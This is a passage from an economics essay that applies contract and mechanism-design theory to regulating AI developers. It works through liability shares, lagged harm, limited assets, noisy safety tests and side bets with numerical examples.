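Biais and colleagues assume that the principal sees every loss immediately. If losses take five years to come to light, the drop in W has to be 706 instead of 333. A firm with a W of 900 is then left with 194. Even if the firm receives no pay for the next five years, its W will grow to only about 411, enough to support 58% of its former size. With immediate detection, the same firm would not have had to shrink.

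The rules for growth also stop working, because careful and careless developers have equally clean records for the first five years. A regulator that allows expansion after three years without a known loss rewards both. A developer that doubles in size every year will be 32 times its original size when its first harm is revealed, and it may have exposed all its new customers to the same carelessness. To apply the model's growth rule, the regulator would have to ignore the latest five years of the record. That would be a severe restriction in a fast-moving industry, though it could be looser if some harms surfaced early.

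Growth also makes the penalty harder to set. The regulator should base the drop in W on the developer's size when it skimped, because its saving depended on that size. Using the later size would multiply the penalty by 32 and could destroy a firm that has since become careful.

By then the firm may also have new owners, who bear the drop in W instead of the sellers. The managers who skipped the precautions may have left. Their successors inherit a lower W, which gives them less reason to be careful. The regulator may also have to shrink a firm whose current managers did nothing wrong. Deferring pay keeps some of the risk on the people who made the original choice.

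A lag also gives the developer private information about its own future. In the original model, both sides always agree on W, so the principal can base the whole contract on W and the size of the firm. A developer that has secretly skimped for three years knows it will probably lose some of its W when the harm emerges, so it has less to lose by skimping again than the principal believes. A contract for late losses would have to deter long runs of skimping as well as single lapses, and would probably need a larger stake than the 706 calculated for one decision.

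### Shutting down a useful supplier

The principal has to reduce the developer's scale after the harm, when the cut can no longer affect how much care the developer took. Biais and colleagues call such cuts inefficient after the fact and assume that both sides can commit to them in advance. The principal is especially tempted to be lenient because it knows that the developer in their model always takes care, so every cut falls on a developer that was merely unlucky.

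Suppose a system is worth 100 a year to the public before counting harm, and a loss has reduced the developer's W from 500 to 167. The contract then requires the developer to shrink by half. If costs and damage shrink in proportion, as in the model, the smaller service is worth 40 a year after expected harm (50 minus 10). Leaving the developer at full size would remove its reason to take care, but the service would still be worth 50 a year (100 minus 50), so the public is better off tolerating the carelessness.

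A developer skips the precautions from the start if it expects the principal to respond to harm by promising it another 167 in future pay. It then loses only 167 when harm occurs, half of what is needed to make it careful. Yet once harm has occurred, the principal would find this option even more tempting, because the promise would bring W back to 333 and restore the incentive at full size. The service would then be worth 80 a year, so the extra promise would pay for itself in about five years.

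Partial leniency also weakens the threat. If a developer thinks the regulator has a one-in-four chance of carrying out a penalty, the penalty has to be four times as large. In the running example, that means about 1,333 with no lag and about 2,820 with a five-year lag.

Customers in Klein and Leffler's market don't face this problem, because they know for certain that the firm cheated. They expect poor quality, so leaving is in their own interest. When customers see only a harm that could also have happened to a careful developer, staying may be the sensible choice, especially if switching is expensive.

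A threat to cut off a supplier is more believable when others can replace it. The agent in the model has skills that nobody else has, so any cut means losing work that nobody else can do. If a second developer offers a similar service, the public loses only the time and money spent switching. A regulator could make its threats more believable by ensuring that important customers, such as hospitals, can move to another supplier. Partial cuts are easier to carry out than a complete shutdown, and refusing permission for a new product disrupts fewer people than withdrawing one they already use. A law that prescribes the cut, or an independent body that decides on it, can make leniency harder, although a legislature can still change the law.

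A long lag before harm is revealed makes all of this harder. A supplier that was easy to replace in its first year may be indispensable by its fifth, once customers have built their work around it. A developer that foresees this has a reason to grow as fast as it can while its record still looks clean.

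## When the developer knows its risk better than the regulator

The analysis so far has assumed that the regulator knows how dangerous the system is and that only the developer's safety effort is hidden. Velasevic and colleagues likewise assume that the client knows what kind of provider it faces. In practice, a developer that has trained and tested a system probably knows its dangers better than any regulator does.

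A developer's private knowledge of its risk is not a problem if the developer can pay for all the harm it causes, because the regulator can hold it fully liable without knowing the risk. The knowledge becomes a problem when the regulator has to pay developers to take part, or when developers cannot cover the harm.

### A menu of liability shares

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, study a regulator that sees a firm's costs but not how efficient the firm is by nature or how hard it works to save money. The model carries over to safety if harm takes the place of cost:

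expected harm = β − e.

Here β is the system's intrinsic risk, which only the developer knows, and e is the amount by which precautions reduce it. Precautions cost the developer ψ(e), and each further reduction costs more than the last.

Suppose a public health service commissions a system that it wants to use even if the system turns out to be of a riskier kind. The state compensates victims and then charges the developer a share b of the harm. In return it pays the developer a fixed sum a. The developer expects to earn

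a − b(β − e) − ψ(e),

and it adds precautions until the next dollar of harm prevented costs it b dollars, or ψ′(e) = b. Effort is efficient when b is 1.

If the regulator knew β, it would set b to 1 and pay just enough to cover the developer's costs. If it doesn't know β, it has to pay enough to cover the costs of the riskiest developer it wants to keep, and a safer developer can take the same contract. The safer developer saves b dollars in charges for each dollar by which its expected harm is lower, and this saving is its information rent. Lowering the share b reduces the rent but also reduces precautions. Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe their earlier result as a similar trade-off between getting the firm to reveal what it knows and getting it to produce efficiently.

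A rent is only a transfer, so the regulator needs a reason to avoid paying it. *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory* (Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues, 1987), a survey of this literature, gives two. The first is that taxes distort the economy, so a dollar of public money costs society 1 + k dollars. The second is that the regulator may care less about the firm's profit than about consumers. Both lead to similar results.

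The regulator's best response is to offer a menu of pairs (a, b) and let each developer choose. Let F(β) be the fraction of developers with risk no higher than β, and f(β) the density of developers at β. The best menu satisfies

ψ′(e) = 1 − [k/(1 + k)] × [F(β)/f(β)] × ψ″(e).

The left side is the marginal cost of effort, which is also the share of harm that a developer of type β bears. The 1 on the right is the benefit of preventing a dollar of harm. The remaining term is the cost of the additional rent. To get one more unit of effort from type β, the regulator has to raise that type's share by ψ″(e), which increases the rent of every safer developer, a fraction F(β) of all developers. Only developers of type β supply the extra effort, which is why f(β) is in the denominator.

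F(β) is zero for the safest type, because no safer type could collect a larger rent. The regulator therefore makes that developer bear all the harm, and its effort is efficient. The regulator accepts less than efficient effort from every riskier type. In the usual case, where F(β)/f(β) rises with β, the developer's share of the harm falls steadily as risk rises.

### Two types of developer

In the running example, precautions cost 10 and prevent 30 of expected harm. To allow for partial precautions, let the cost of preventing an amount e of expected harm be ψ(e) = e³/2,700. Preventing 30 then still costs 10, and 30 is the efficient amount. Without precautions, half of all developers have a system that causes the harm of 1,000 with probability 5%, and the other half have one that causes it with probability 8%. A dollar of public money costs society 1.30. Because the harm either occurs or doesn't,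 any payment rule based on it amounts to a fixed sum and a charge if the harm occurs.

| | Safer developer | Riskier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Charge if harm occurs | 1,000 | 633 |
| Fixed payment | 49.0 | 40.6 |
| Spending on precautions | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Probability of harm with precautions | 2% | 5.6% |
| Expected profit | 19.0 | 0 |

The safer developer would also earn 19.0 under the riskier developer's contract, so it has no reason to switch. The riskier developer would lose 11 by switching. If the regulator charged everyone 1,000, the safer developer's rent would be 30. Charging riskier developers less reduces that rent by 11, while the loss from harm that was worth preventing is only 1.2 per riskier developer.

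If each kind of developer expected to earn 60 from selling the system, the fixed payments would become licence fees of 11.0 and 19.4, and a developer would pay a lower fee if it accepted more liability.

The next table compares the menu with simpler rules. The cost to society includes harm, precautions and the burden of taxation.

| Rule | Average cost to society |
|---|---|
| Regulator knows each developer's risk | 58.5 |
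| Menu above | 62.1 |
| Everyone bears 79% of the harm | 62.5 |
| Everyone bears all the harm | 63.0 |
| Developers choose between all the harm and none | 71.5 |
| Nobody bears any harm | 84.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from making developers bear a large share of the harm. Letting them choose the share from a menu adds little, which may be one reason menus are uncommon. *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an observation that the construction industry uses variants of fixed-price and cost-plus contracts instead of menus.

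The all-or-nothing menu does badly here because the riskier developer takes no precautions. It does better in other settings, such as a numerical example by Rogerson, reported in Abito (2017), where a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement of costs achieved over 75% of the welfare of the best mechanism.

In this example, the regulator pays a rent only because the developer's effort and risk are both hidden. If the regulator could see precautions, it would pay 10 for them and let the state bear the harm, so the developer's risk wouldn't matter. Because it can't see them, it has to motivate the developer by making the developer's payoff depend on harm, without knowing the developer's risk.

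#### Renewing the licence

The menu also relies on the regulator's promise not to use what it learns. Laffont and Tirole's 1988 paper extends the model to repeated relationships, where this promise is hard to keep. Suppose the regulator sets new terms after a year. A developer that chose full liability has revealed that it is safe, so the regulator will offer it 30 in the second year, which leaves it no profit. If it had passed for a risky developer, the regulator would have offered it 60, half of it profit.

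To get the safer developer to reveal that it is safer, the regulator would have to add about 26 to its first-year payment (30, discounted at 15%). The riskier developer would then take the same contract, make a profit of about 15 in the first year, and leave before the second. AI developers replace their systems often, and a regulator that reviews the terms with each new release would face this problem.

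### Noise and the limit on losses

Realised harm is a very noisy measure of β − e. A developer that has cut its expected harm to 20 will see a harm of either zero or 1,000. If the developer is risk-neutral and can pay any sum, the noise doesn't matter, because a 2% chance of losing 1,000 is as bad for it as a certain loss of 20. In the Laffont–Tirole model, with risks spread over a continuous range, the regulator does as well with noisy harm as it would if it observed β − e directly. Similarly, Harris and Raviv (1979) prove that when only effort is hidden, a principal gains nothing from monitoring the actions of a risk-neutral agent.

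A cap on losses changes this. A developer with 200 in assets can pay a guaranteed charge of 20, but it can't pay a charge of 1,000 that falls due one time in fifty. It can lose at most 200, so its expected payment falls from 20 to 4. The regulator could hold back the fixed payment of 49 until the risk has passed, but that would raise the amount at stake to only 249, about a quarter of the charge. To put more at stake, the regulator would have to promise a larger bonus and pay the limited-liability rent described earlier.

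Gary-Bobo and Spiegel (2006) depart from the classical model by requiring that the firm's realized profit never fall below a given level. Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, studies menus of contracts when the principal cannot impose losses on the agent and the agent can choose the whole distribution of outcomes. In some cases a single contract is best, while in others the principal also restricts which outcomes a contract covers, for example by excluding some low outputs from the contract meant for the more productive type.

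### How uniform terms drive out the wrong developers

Suppose the state covers all harm from a fund and charges every developer the same levy. No developer then takes precautions, so a safer developer's system causes 50 of expected harm and a riskier developer's causes 80. With equal numbers of each type, the levy has to be 65. At that levy, a safer developer that earns 60 from its system leaves the market, although it earns more than the harm it causes, and a riskier developer that earns 70 stays, although it earns less. Once the safer developers have gone, the levy has to rise to 80.

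*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for businesses that use AI agents, lists the same failure. When the insurer charges all customers the same rate, low-risk customers leave and high-risk customers buy the most cover. The study proposes basing each customer's rate on how that customer actually uses its agents.

A penalty that depends on harm works better, because riskier developers expect to pay it more often. But this effect is weaker when developers have limited assets. If both developers have only 200, each bears a fifth of the harm. Releasing the system and taking modest precautions then costs the safer developer 8.2 and the riskier one 14.2, a difference of 6, although their expected harms differ by 30.

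A riskier system that earns 7 more than a safer one, perhaps because it refuses fewer requests, can therefore stay on the market when the safer one cannot. Suppose the safer system earns 8, the riskier one earns 15, and each gives the public a further benefit of 40. The safer developer withdraws, although its system would have left society 10.5 better off, while the riskier developer releases a system that leaves society 12.5 worse off. A higher penalty would not help, because neither developer could pay it. Charging every developer an extra fee could remove the riskier system, but would make it even harder for the safer one to return.

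### Paying for launches that pass a noisy test

Regulators and companies often test a product before approving it instead of waiting to see whether it causes harm. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the test is unreliable and the person proposing the product knows more about it than the person paying. The setting is an internet company whose engineers propose new features and try them on real users. A developer deciding whether to submit a model for a safety evaluation is in a similar position to these engineers, though the paper is not about AI safety.

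In the model, a feature has a known default quality with probability 1 − p and another quality, which only the engineer knows, with probability p. Running the test costs the engineer c and the company κ. If the measured result passes a fixed threshold, the company launches the feature and pays the engineer a launch bonus plus a share of the feature's true long-run value. If the feature turns out to be harmful, the engineer instead pays a share of the loss, up to r. Both sides are risk-neutral.

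Without the limit r, the company can give the engineer a share c/(c + κ) of the long-run value and no bonus. The engineer then bears the same share of the costs as of the results, so it runs a test only if the expected total surplus is positive. The company always earns a fraction κ/(c + κ) of what it would have earned if it had known the hidden quality in advance. If a test costs the engineer c = 1 and the company κ = 3, the company earns 75% of that amount.

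If the engineer's losses are capped, the contract can lead the engineer to run a test that isn't worth its cost. Suppose, with the same costs, a feature has a 20% chance of launching and bringing in 40, a 10% chance of launching and doing 60 of damage, and a 70% chance of failing the test. Its expected value is 2, less than the 4 that the test costs, so the test shouldn't be run. An engineer with a 25% share and no cap on losses would lose 0.5 on average by running the test, and so wouldn't run it. If the engineer can lose at most 5 on a harmful launch, the engineer gains 0.5 on average and runs the test, and the company loses 2.5 on average.

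This requires both a noisy test and the limit. If the test were perfect, harmful features would never launch and the limit would never matter.

The remedy depends on the default quality. If that quality is too low to justify a test on its own, some contract always guarantees the company a positive fraction of the full-information payoff, whatever the limit. The best contract is often a launch bonus with no sharing, even though such bonuses might seem only to reward luck.

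If the default quality is high, the features that nobody should test are the moderately harmful ones. A very harmful feature almost always fails the test, while a moderately harmful one often slips through. Liu and colleagues find two thresholds for the engineer's maximum loss r:

- At or below the lower threshold, no contract of this form guarantees the company any positive fraction.
- Between the thresholds, only a mixture of bonus and sharing can do so.
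- At or above the upper threshold, sharing alone makes the engineer test the right features, although the company's guaranteed fraction can still be zero.

Both thresholds are proportional to the engineer's own cost of testing. As that cost shrinks relative to the total, the guarantee approaches 100% for any r above the lower threshold. This favours publicly funded evaluations, at least if developers can't get dangerous systems through them by trying repeatedly. The model doesn't include repeated attempts.

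If the engineer may know any distribution of possible qualities, subject to a minimum chance that the feature is harmless, no contract in this class guarantees a positive fraction. Projects close to breaking even cause this failure, and a positive guarantee becomes possible again if the company requires it only for sufficiently valuable projects.

The assumption that very harmful features almost always fail testing is reasonable for a website, where a disastrous change shows up in the number of clicks. It is much less reasonable for AI, because a model with a rare but catastrophic flaw may easily pass an evaluation that never triggers it. The evaluation then does not screen out the worst systems.

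### How large the loss can become

With two types, hidden risk raised the cost to society from 58.5 to 62.1. The loss can be much larger with many developers and many types. In *Matching Tasks to Agents*, Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026) consider a principal that assigns one task to one of N agents, each with K possible types. An agent's type determines its cost of effort and its chance of success. The principal pays only for success, and the chosen agent either works or does not.

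Bollini and colleagues compare the profit from the best mechanism with what a principal would earn if it could see every agent's type but still had to motivate effort. With N agents and K types each, the best mechanism yields at least 1/(NK) of the informed principal's profit. The principal can get this much by choosing one agent and one payment in advance. No mechanism can guarantee much more, because in one example the informed principal earns at least NK/8 times what the best mechanism yields. With ten agents and five types each, the guarantee is 2% of the informed principal's profit, and the best mechanism in that example yields at most 16%.

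The example is contrived. Almost every agent is of a cheap type that rarely succeeds, and recruiting each better type would raise the pay of all the cheaper types by as much as the better type brings in. The example shows how large the losses can get, but typical losses may be far smaller.

In this model, an agent that does no work never succeeds, so an informed principal can motivate effort without paying any rent, and the whole gap comes from hidden information. Safety contracts are different, because 95% of careless developers in the running example cause no harm. Even an informed regulator would have to pay a rent to developers with few assets, and the bound does not cover that loss.

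### Computing the contract

The single-task mechanism of Bollini and colleagues is easy to compute. An agent's incentives depend only on the ratio of its cost to its chance of success, so the principal can rank each agent's types on a single scale, even though the principal's profit also depends separately on the chance of success. In more general problems, a computer can find the best contract quickly if the agent's type is known, by working out the cheapest way to induce each action. If the type is unknown, the problem is hard because the computer must also consider which type will take which action, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

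Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, prove that no fast algorithm can always find the best contract or menu, or even get within a certain fixed percentage of it. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe. Five actions are enough to make the problem hard. If all types have the same costs, a contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward always secures at least a fraction on the order of 1/(n log T) of the total surplus, where n is the number of actions and T the number of types.

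Castiglioni and colleagues show that even when types differ only in a single number, such as the cost per unit of effort, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the profit from the best menu. They also find that the best menu can earn up to about n times as much as the best single contract, so the menu's small advantage in the two-type example does not hold in general.

Limited liability is again part of the problem. Castiglioni and colleagues show that a single contract does as well as any menu, and is easy to compute, if the principal can impose unlimited losses and no action has the same odds over outcomes as a weighted combination of the others. The second condition requires at least as many possible outcomes as actions, so a regulator that sees only harm or no harm could not meet it for a developer with three or more levels of care.

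A regulator may still be able to compute a good contract, because these hardness results apply to large problems. Guruganesh and colleagues give an algorithm that quickly finds the best single contract when there are few possible outcomes, and the best menu when there are few types. Menus that include lotteries over contracts are also easy to compute, though a regulator might have trouble defending a rule that sets a developer's liability by chance.

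## Where the first-best results of mechanism design fail

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people who hold private information. Under several of its best-known theorems, private information causes no loss of efficiency, because the right payments lead everyone to report truthfully and the planner then picks the efficient outcome. The regulator that offered a menu of liability shares did not achieve this, and the cost to society was 62.1 per developer instead of 58.5. The theorems avoid this loss by assuming conditions that rarely hold when effort is hidden, harm appears late or developers have limited assets.

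### Charging developers for their effect on others

Suppose two developers want this month's only slot at a public testing centre. Waiting a month would cost the first developer 12 and the second 7, and each knows only its own figure. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each reports its cost of waiting, the developer with the higher report gets the slot, and it pays the loss it imposes on the other, here 7. Neither gains by lying. If the first developer reported less than 7, it would save the payment of 7 but lose 12 by waiting. If the second reported more than 12, it would pay 12 for a slot worth 7 to it.

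The testing centre has to keep the payment, because a loser that received it would have a reason to inflate its report. The expected-externality or AGV mechanism, which Arrow and, separately, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published in 1979, keeps the money among the developers. Each developer pays the other the loss that its report would impose on average. If waiting costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, a first developer that reports 12 pays 3.6 and a second that reports 7 pays 1.2, so the first pays the second a net 2.4. The second developer cannot raise the 3.6 it receives, because that amount depends only on the first developer's report.

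Both mechanisms require private values, meaning that what an outcome is worth to each party depends only on what that party knows. Waiting costs fit this assumption, but harm doesn't, because the public's expected loss from a release depends on what the developer knows about its system.

Suppose a system earns its developer 22 and has a 5% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If a regulator charges for expected harm at release, based on the developer's own estimate of the risk, an honest developer owes 50 and holds the system back. A developer that reports 1% owes 10 and profits by 12, while the public is 40 worse off on average. A charge fixed at release also gives the developer no reason to take precautions afterwards. He and Li (2016) note that both VCG and AGV stop working when one party's information affects another's payoff.

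### Waiting for the results

*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) shows that a mechanism can be efficient even when one party's payoff depends on what others know and the parties' signals are independent. Earlier proofs that this was impossible implicitly assumed that nobody observes their own payoff from the outcome before the final payments. In Mezzetti's mechanism, the parties first report what they know, and the planner picks an outcome. They then observe their payoffs from that outcome and report those too, and the final payments depend on these second reports.

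If a mechanism pays each party the sum of what the others report, a developer loses 1,000 when the public reports a loss of 1,000. The developer therefore no longer gains by understating its risk, and it bears the consequences of its hidden effort. It owes the same amount as under full liability, so the mechanism also fails when the developer has too few assets to pay.

A revelation lag weakens the mechanism even for a developer that can pay. Suppose the harm occurs in year five and the developer pays for it then. With precautions, the release costs society 25.6 in present value but the developer only 19.4, so the developer releases a system that earns 22. Multiplying the damages, as described earlier, would correct this.

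Victims may also have no incentive to report harm truthfully. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* points out that a party's payment in Mezzetti's mechanism does not depend on its own second report, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. A hospital that would rather not admit to leaked records could report no harm without changing its payment. The paper proposes a version in which truthful second reports are strictly better, but this version gives up subgame perfection, the requirement that everyone would still want to follow the plan when their turn came. Paying the damages to victims would also encourage them to report harm, but it could lead them to exaggerate. Courts deal with exaggeration by demanding proof, which lengthens the lag.

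### Reports and hidden actions over time

When a relationship lasts for several periods, AGV payments can fail even if values are private. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) provides a version that works over many periods. An earlier draft by Athey and Segal gives the example of a buyer that learns the seller's costs from their first trade. In the second trade, AGV would still charge the buyer for the seller's average cost. A buyer that learns the seller's costs are high therefore exaggerates how much it values the product, and the seller produces too much.

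Their solution is to pay each party the change in the others' expected payoffs caused by its latest report. If a party reports truthfully, these changes average zero, whatever the others have reported. The others can therefore fund its incentive payment without being able to manipulate how much they expect to pay.

Athey and Segal do allow hidden actions. In one of their examples, a buyer makes a hidden investment that affects how much it will value the product later. Their simplest scheme, the Team Mechanism, pays each party the sum of everyone else's payoffs, so each party gains or loses as much as the whole group does. Each party therefore reports truthfully and chooses its hidden actions efficiently. For a safety contract, this again amounts to full liability, but the payments don't cancel out, so somebody outside the group has to supply or absorb the difference.

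Athey and Segal also need independent types to balance the budget, meaning that one party's private information must not affect what another party later observes, except through public decisions. Safety effort violates this assumption because precautions that only the developer can see determine how often victims suffer harm. Under the balanced scheme, the developer pays for the effects of its own reports. A developer that secretly skips precautions changes no report, so it pays nothing for the extra harm.

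The parties also have to be willing to stay in the scheme. Athey and Segal show that they will stay if they are patient enough, the relationship has no fixed end and private information doesn't persist too long. The last condition may not hold for AI, because a hidden flaw may persist for as long as people use the system.

Many other dynamic results leave out hidden actions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) notes that in Pavan, Segal and Toikka's (2014) standard model of private information that changes over time, the mechanism assigns the outcome directly, so nobody has to be motivated to carry it out.

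### Bets on a rival's report

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, study a seller whose bidders have correlated information, so that what one bidder knows helps to predict what another knows. They work out exactly when the seller can earn as much as if it knew the most each bidder would pay. The seller does this by making each bidder accept a bet on what the others report.

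The same idea could apply to two developers that train similar models on similar data. Suppose a developer with a safe system thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival's system is also safe, while a developer with a risky system puts that chance at 40%. A developer would gain 20 by passing off a risky system as safe. The regulator requires any developer that reports a safe system to take a bet that pays 40 if the rival also reports a safe system and costs 60 if it doesn't. A developer with a safe system expects to break even on the bet, but one with a risky system expects to lose 20, which cancels its gain from lying.

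The regulator can settle this bet as soon as both reports are in, so it has no revelation lag. The stakes are also moderate as long as the two developers' risks are closely related. But if the chances were 51% and 49%, the bet would have to pay 490 and cost 510.

With more than two types, the theorem needs every type to have distinctive beliefs. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, describe this condition as linear independence, meaning that no type's probabilities for the signal are a weighted combination of the other types' probabilities. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that whether the condition almost always holds, as is usually claimed, depends on which beliefs the model allows. Full extraction fails if a party's beliefs about others do not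 reveal its own preferences. For example, suppose two developers both put the chance of a safe rival at 60%, but one would gain 20 by lying and the other 50. They will value any bet on the rival's report equally, so no such bet can tell them apart.

Tian (2026), in *A General Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, finds a further limit when risk varies continuously. Under a quadratic penalty, halving the size of a lie cuts the expected penalty to a quarter but may only halve the gain, so the gain from a small enough lie can exceed the expected penalty.

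The bet on a rival's report has two other weaknesses in safety contracts. If both developers are risky and both report safe systems, each wins 40 on top of its gain of 20, so a developer that expects its rival to lie should lie too. The rival's report also doesn't depend on how careful the developer is, so the bet may reveal the developer's risk but doesn't motivate precautions.

### A side bet on harm

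The regulator can instead make payments depend on the harm itself. Riordan and Sappington, in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (1988), study a buyer who doesn't know a risk-neutral seller's costs when they sign the contract. They find conditions under which a later public signal correlated with those costs lets the buyer do as well as if it had known them from the start, leaving the seller no rent.

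Suppose a health service is buying an AI system. A safe design causes harm with probability 1% and a risky one with probability 3%. The safe design costs 20 more to run and the service covers running costs, so a developer with a risky design would gain 20 by claiming it is safe. The service therefore requires anyone who claims to have a safe design to take a side bet that pays the developer 10 if no harm occurs and costs the developer 990 if it does.

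- The safe developer expects 99% × 10 − 1% × 990 = 0.
- The risky developer expects 97% × 10 − 3% × 990 = −20.

The risky developer no longer gains by posing as safe, and the safe developer breaks even. In general, if g is the gain from posing, p the safe type's probability of no harm and q the risky type's, the bet has to pay g(1 − p)/(p − q) if there is no harm and charge gp/(p − q) if there is. The penalty grows as the two probabilities get closer. If harm were a hundred times rarer for both types, the penalty would be about 100,000.

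The service could achieve the same result by paying the developer 10 and making it liable for 1,000 in damages. This gives the developer the efficient incentive to take precautions only if the harm also happens to be 1,000. If posing as safe were worth 30, the total stake would have to rise to 1,500, and the developer would spend too much on precautions. A single signal cannot always both reveal risk and motivate the right amount of effort.

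#### More than two kinds of developer

Riordan and Sappington's theorem covers any number of types if the signal has at least as many possible values. A signal that shows only whether harm occurred is therefore enough for two types. With more types, whether that signal is enough depends on how the types' costs compare.

Suppose three designs cause harm with probability 3%, 2% and 1% and cost 0, 15 and 20 to run. The bet for the middle design needs a total stake of at least 1,500 to deter the developer with the riskiest design, who would otherwise gain 15 by claiming to have the middle one. But with a stake above 500, the developer with the safest design would take the bet, because its expected winnings would exceed the 5 in running costs it could no longer recover. No bet satisfies both conditions. If the middle design cost 5 to run instead, any stake between 500 and 1,500 would work.

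A signal with more values gives the regulator more ways to design the bet. Danau and Vinella show that when the developer can bear large enough losses, the bet most likely to work has three levels of profit for each type. The developer gets a reward after the signal value that most favours its report, an intermediate profit after the value that least favours it, and a penalty after any other value. This odd arrangement makes it easier to deter types on one side of a middle type from claiming to be that type, without attracting types on the other side.

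#### Limited assets and the lag

The next table shows the largest fair bet the service can use in the two-design example, up to the size needed to cancel the gain of 20. With a lag, both sides settle the bet in year five. The last column is in present value to the developer.

| Developer | Payment if no harm | Penalty if harm | Cost of the bet to a risky developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay any sum, no lag | 10 | 990 | 20 |
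| Has 200, no lag | 2 | 200 | 4.0 |
| Can pay any sum, five-year lag | 21 | 2,096 | 20 |
| Has 200 in year five, five-year lag | 2 | 200 | 1.9 |

With assets of 200 and no lag, the risky developer still gains 16 by lying. The service could pay it 16 for admitting its risk. Raising the payout for winning the bet would not help, because a risky developer that poses as safe wins 97% of the time and would gain even more.

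Because of the lag, the penalty of about 2,100 is due in year five, when the developer may no longer have the money. A bond would secure the penalty, but the developer would have to deposit 1,632 today. Waiting five years to get the deposit back would cost the developer 642, which is 32 times the gain from lying that the bet was meant to remove.

A court must also be able to verify the signal. Strausz (2005), in *Interim Information in Long Term Contracts*, finds that verifiable information arriving during a contract solves every problem of asymmetric information. A regulator doesn't have such a signal if it suspects that an AI system caused harm but can't prove the link.

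### What bounded penalties achieve

Danau and Vinella credit Demougin and Garvie (1991) with the first analysis of later signals when the agent has limited liability. Demougin and Garvie consider a two-valued signal and two kinds of protection for the agent, one that rules out losses and one that rules out payments to the principal.

Gary-Bobo and Spiegel (2006), in *Optimal state-contingent regulation under limited liability*, set a maximum loss L that the firm can sustain in any state. As Danau and Vinella present their result, in the cases they consider, the regulator can reach the first best only if every type satisfies

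L ≥ (marginal gain from misreporting) × (probability of the reward signal) / (rate at which that probability changes with type).

The condition is the continuous version of the penalty formula above. In the example, the developer gains 10 for each percentage point by which it understates risk, so the maximum loss must be at least 10 × 0.99/0.01, or 990. If the signal has several values, the regulator should reward one and impose the same penalty after all the others, to keep the largest penalty as small as possible.

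The principal can lose the first best without giving the agent a rent. In Danau and Vinella's model, this happens when the agent can bear losses large enough to deter small lies but not large ones. The principal then changes how much it buys from some types. It also has to pay a rent for honesty only when the limit on the agent's losses is tighter.

In *Endogenous Punishments in Agency with Verifiable Ex Post Information*, Kessler, Lülfesmann and Schmitz (2005) study an agent with limited wealth whose maximum penalty depends on the size of the transaction. A customer might then commission a larger deployment than it needs so that it has more pay to withhold if harm occurs. Kessler and colleagues show that a later signal can worsen distortions and even increase the agent's rent. A principal that can commit is still no worse off, because it could ignore the signal, but more information need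 not bring the outcome closer to efficiency.

### Risk aversion, disagreement and commitment

*Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) reports a result by Robert that full extraction also fails if bidders are risk-averse. Under logarithmic utility, accepting the fair side bet (win 10 or lose 990) is as bad as a certain loss of about 0.5 for a developer with wealth of 10,000. For a founder with wealth of 1,000, the equivalent loss is about 36, which is more than the gain of 20 that the bet removes.

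The bet also requires the regulator and the developer to agree about probabilities. If the safe developer believes that its system has a 1.5% chance of causing harm, not 1%, it expects to lose 5 and refuses the bet. If a risky developer wrongly believes that its system has a 1% chance of causing harm, it expects to lose nothing and accepts. The bet therefore separates developers by how dangerous they believe their systems are, which may differ from the actual danger. For a new type of AI system, neither side is likely to know the probability of serious harm to within half a percentage point.

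Both sides may later want to cancel the bet. Once the risky developers have stayed away, the regulator knows that everyone who accepted is safe. The founder with wealth of 1,000 would pay up to about 36 to cancel it, and the regulator would lose nothing on average by agreeing. But if risky developers expect this, they will claim to be safe too.

Collecting the penalty may be even harder, because the state would be punishing a developer that was merely unlucky and whose customers may depend on it. The threat to shrink a useful supplier has the same problem.

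A regulator that sets new terms every year also has trouble promising not to use what it has learned. Laffont and Tirole find that when the regulator is only slightly uncertain about the firm's ability, the best scheme involves a lot of pooling, in which many types of firm choose the same terms and so reveal little about themselves. The theorems above instead rely on truthful reports that reveal each type.

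### Hidden risk and hidden effort together

Tian's general theory compares four cases: the principal sees both the agent's type and its effort, only the effort, only the type, or neither. The principal never gains from seeing less. Seeing only one of the two may not achieve the first best, and the loss from hiding both is not simply the sum of the losses from hiding each.

Two small examples from Tian illustrate this. In the first, the agent can either use a facility, which it values at between 0 and 1, or do a job that costs it 1 and brings the principal 3. In the second, the only option is a job that costs the agent between 1 and 2 and brings the principal 4. In both, the private value or cost is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. Hidden effort leaves no evidence, so an agent whose effort is hidden never does the job. The table shows the principal's expected payoff.

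| | Facility or job | Job only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 2 | 2.5 |
| Only type hidden | 2 | 2 |
| Only effort hidden | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both hidden | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sum of the separate losses | 1.5 | 3 |
| Loss when both are hidden | 1.75 | 2.5 |

In the first example, the principal would always choose the job if it could see effort, so the agent's private information about the facility wouldn't matter. With effort hidden, the principal has to charge for the facility instead, and not knowing the facility's value to the agent lowers the principal's payoff by another 0.25. In the second example, hidden effort already eliminates the whole payoff, so hidden information can't reduce it further.

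The menu of liability shares is a stronger example of a combined loss that exceeds the sum of the separate losses. Hidden effort alone and hidden risk alone each caused no loss, but together they caused a social loss of 3.6 per developer.

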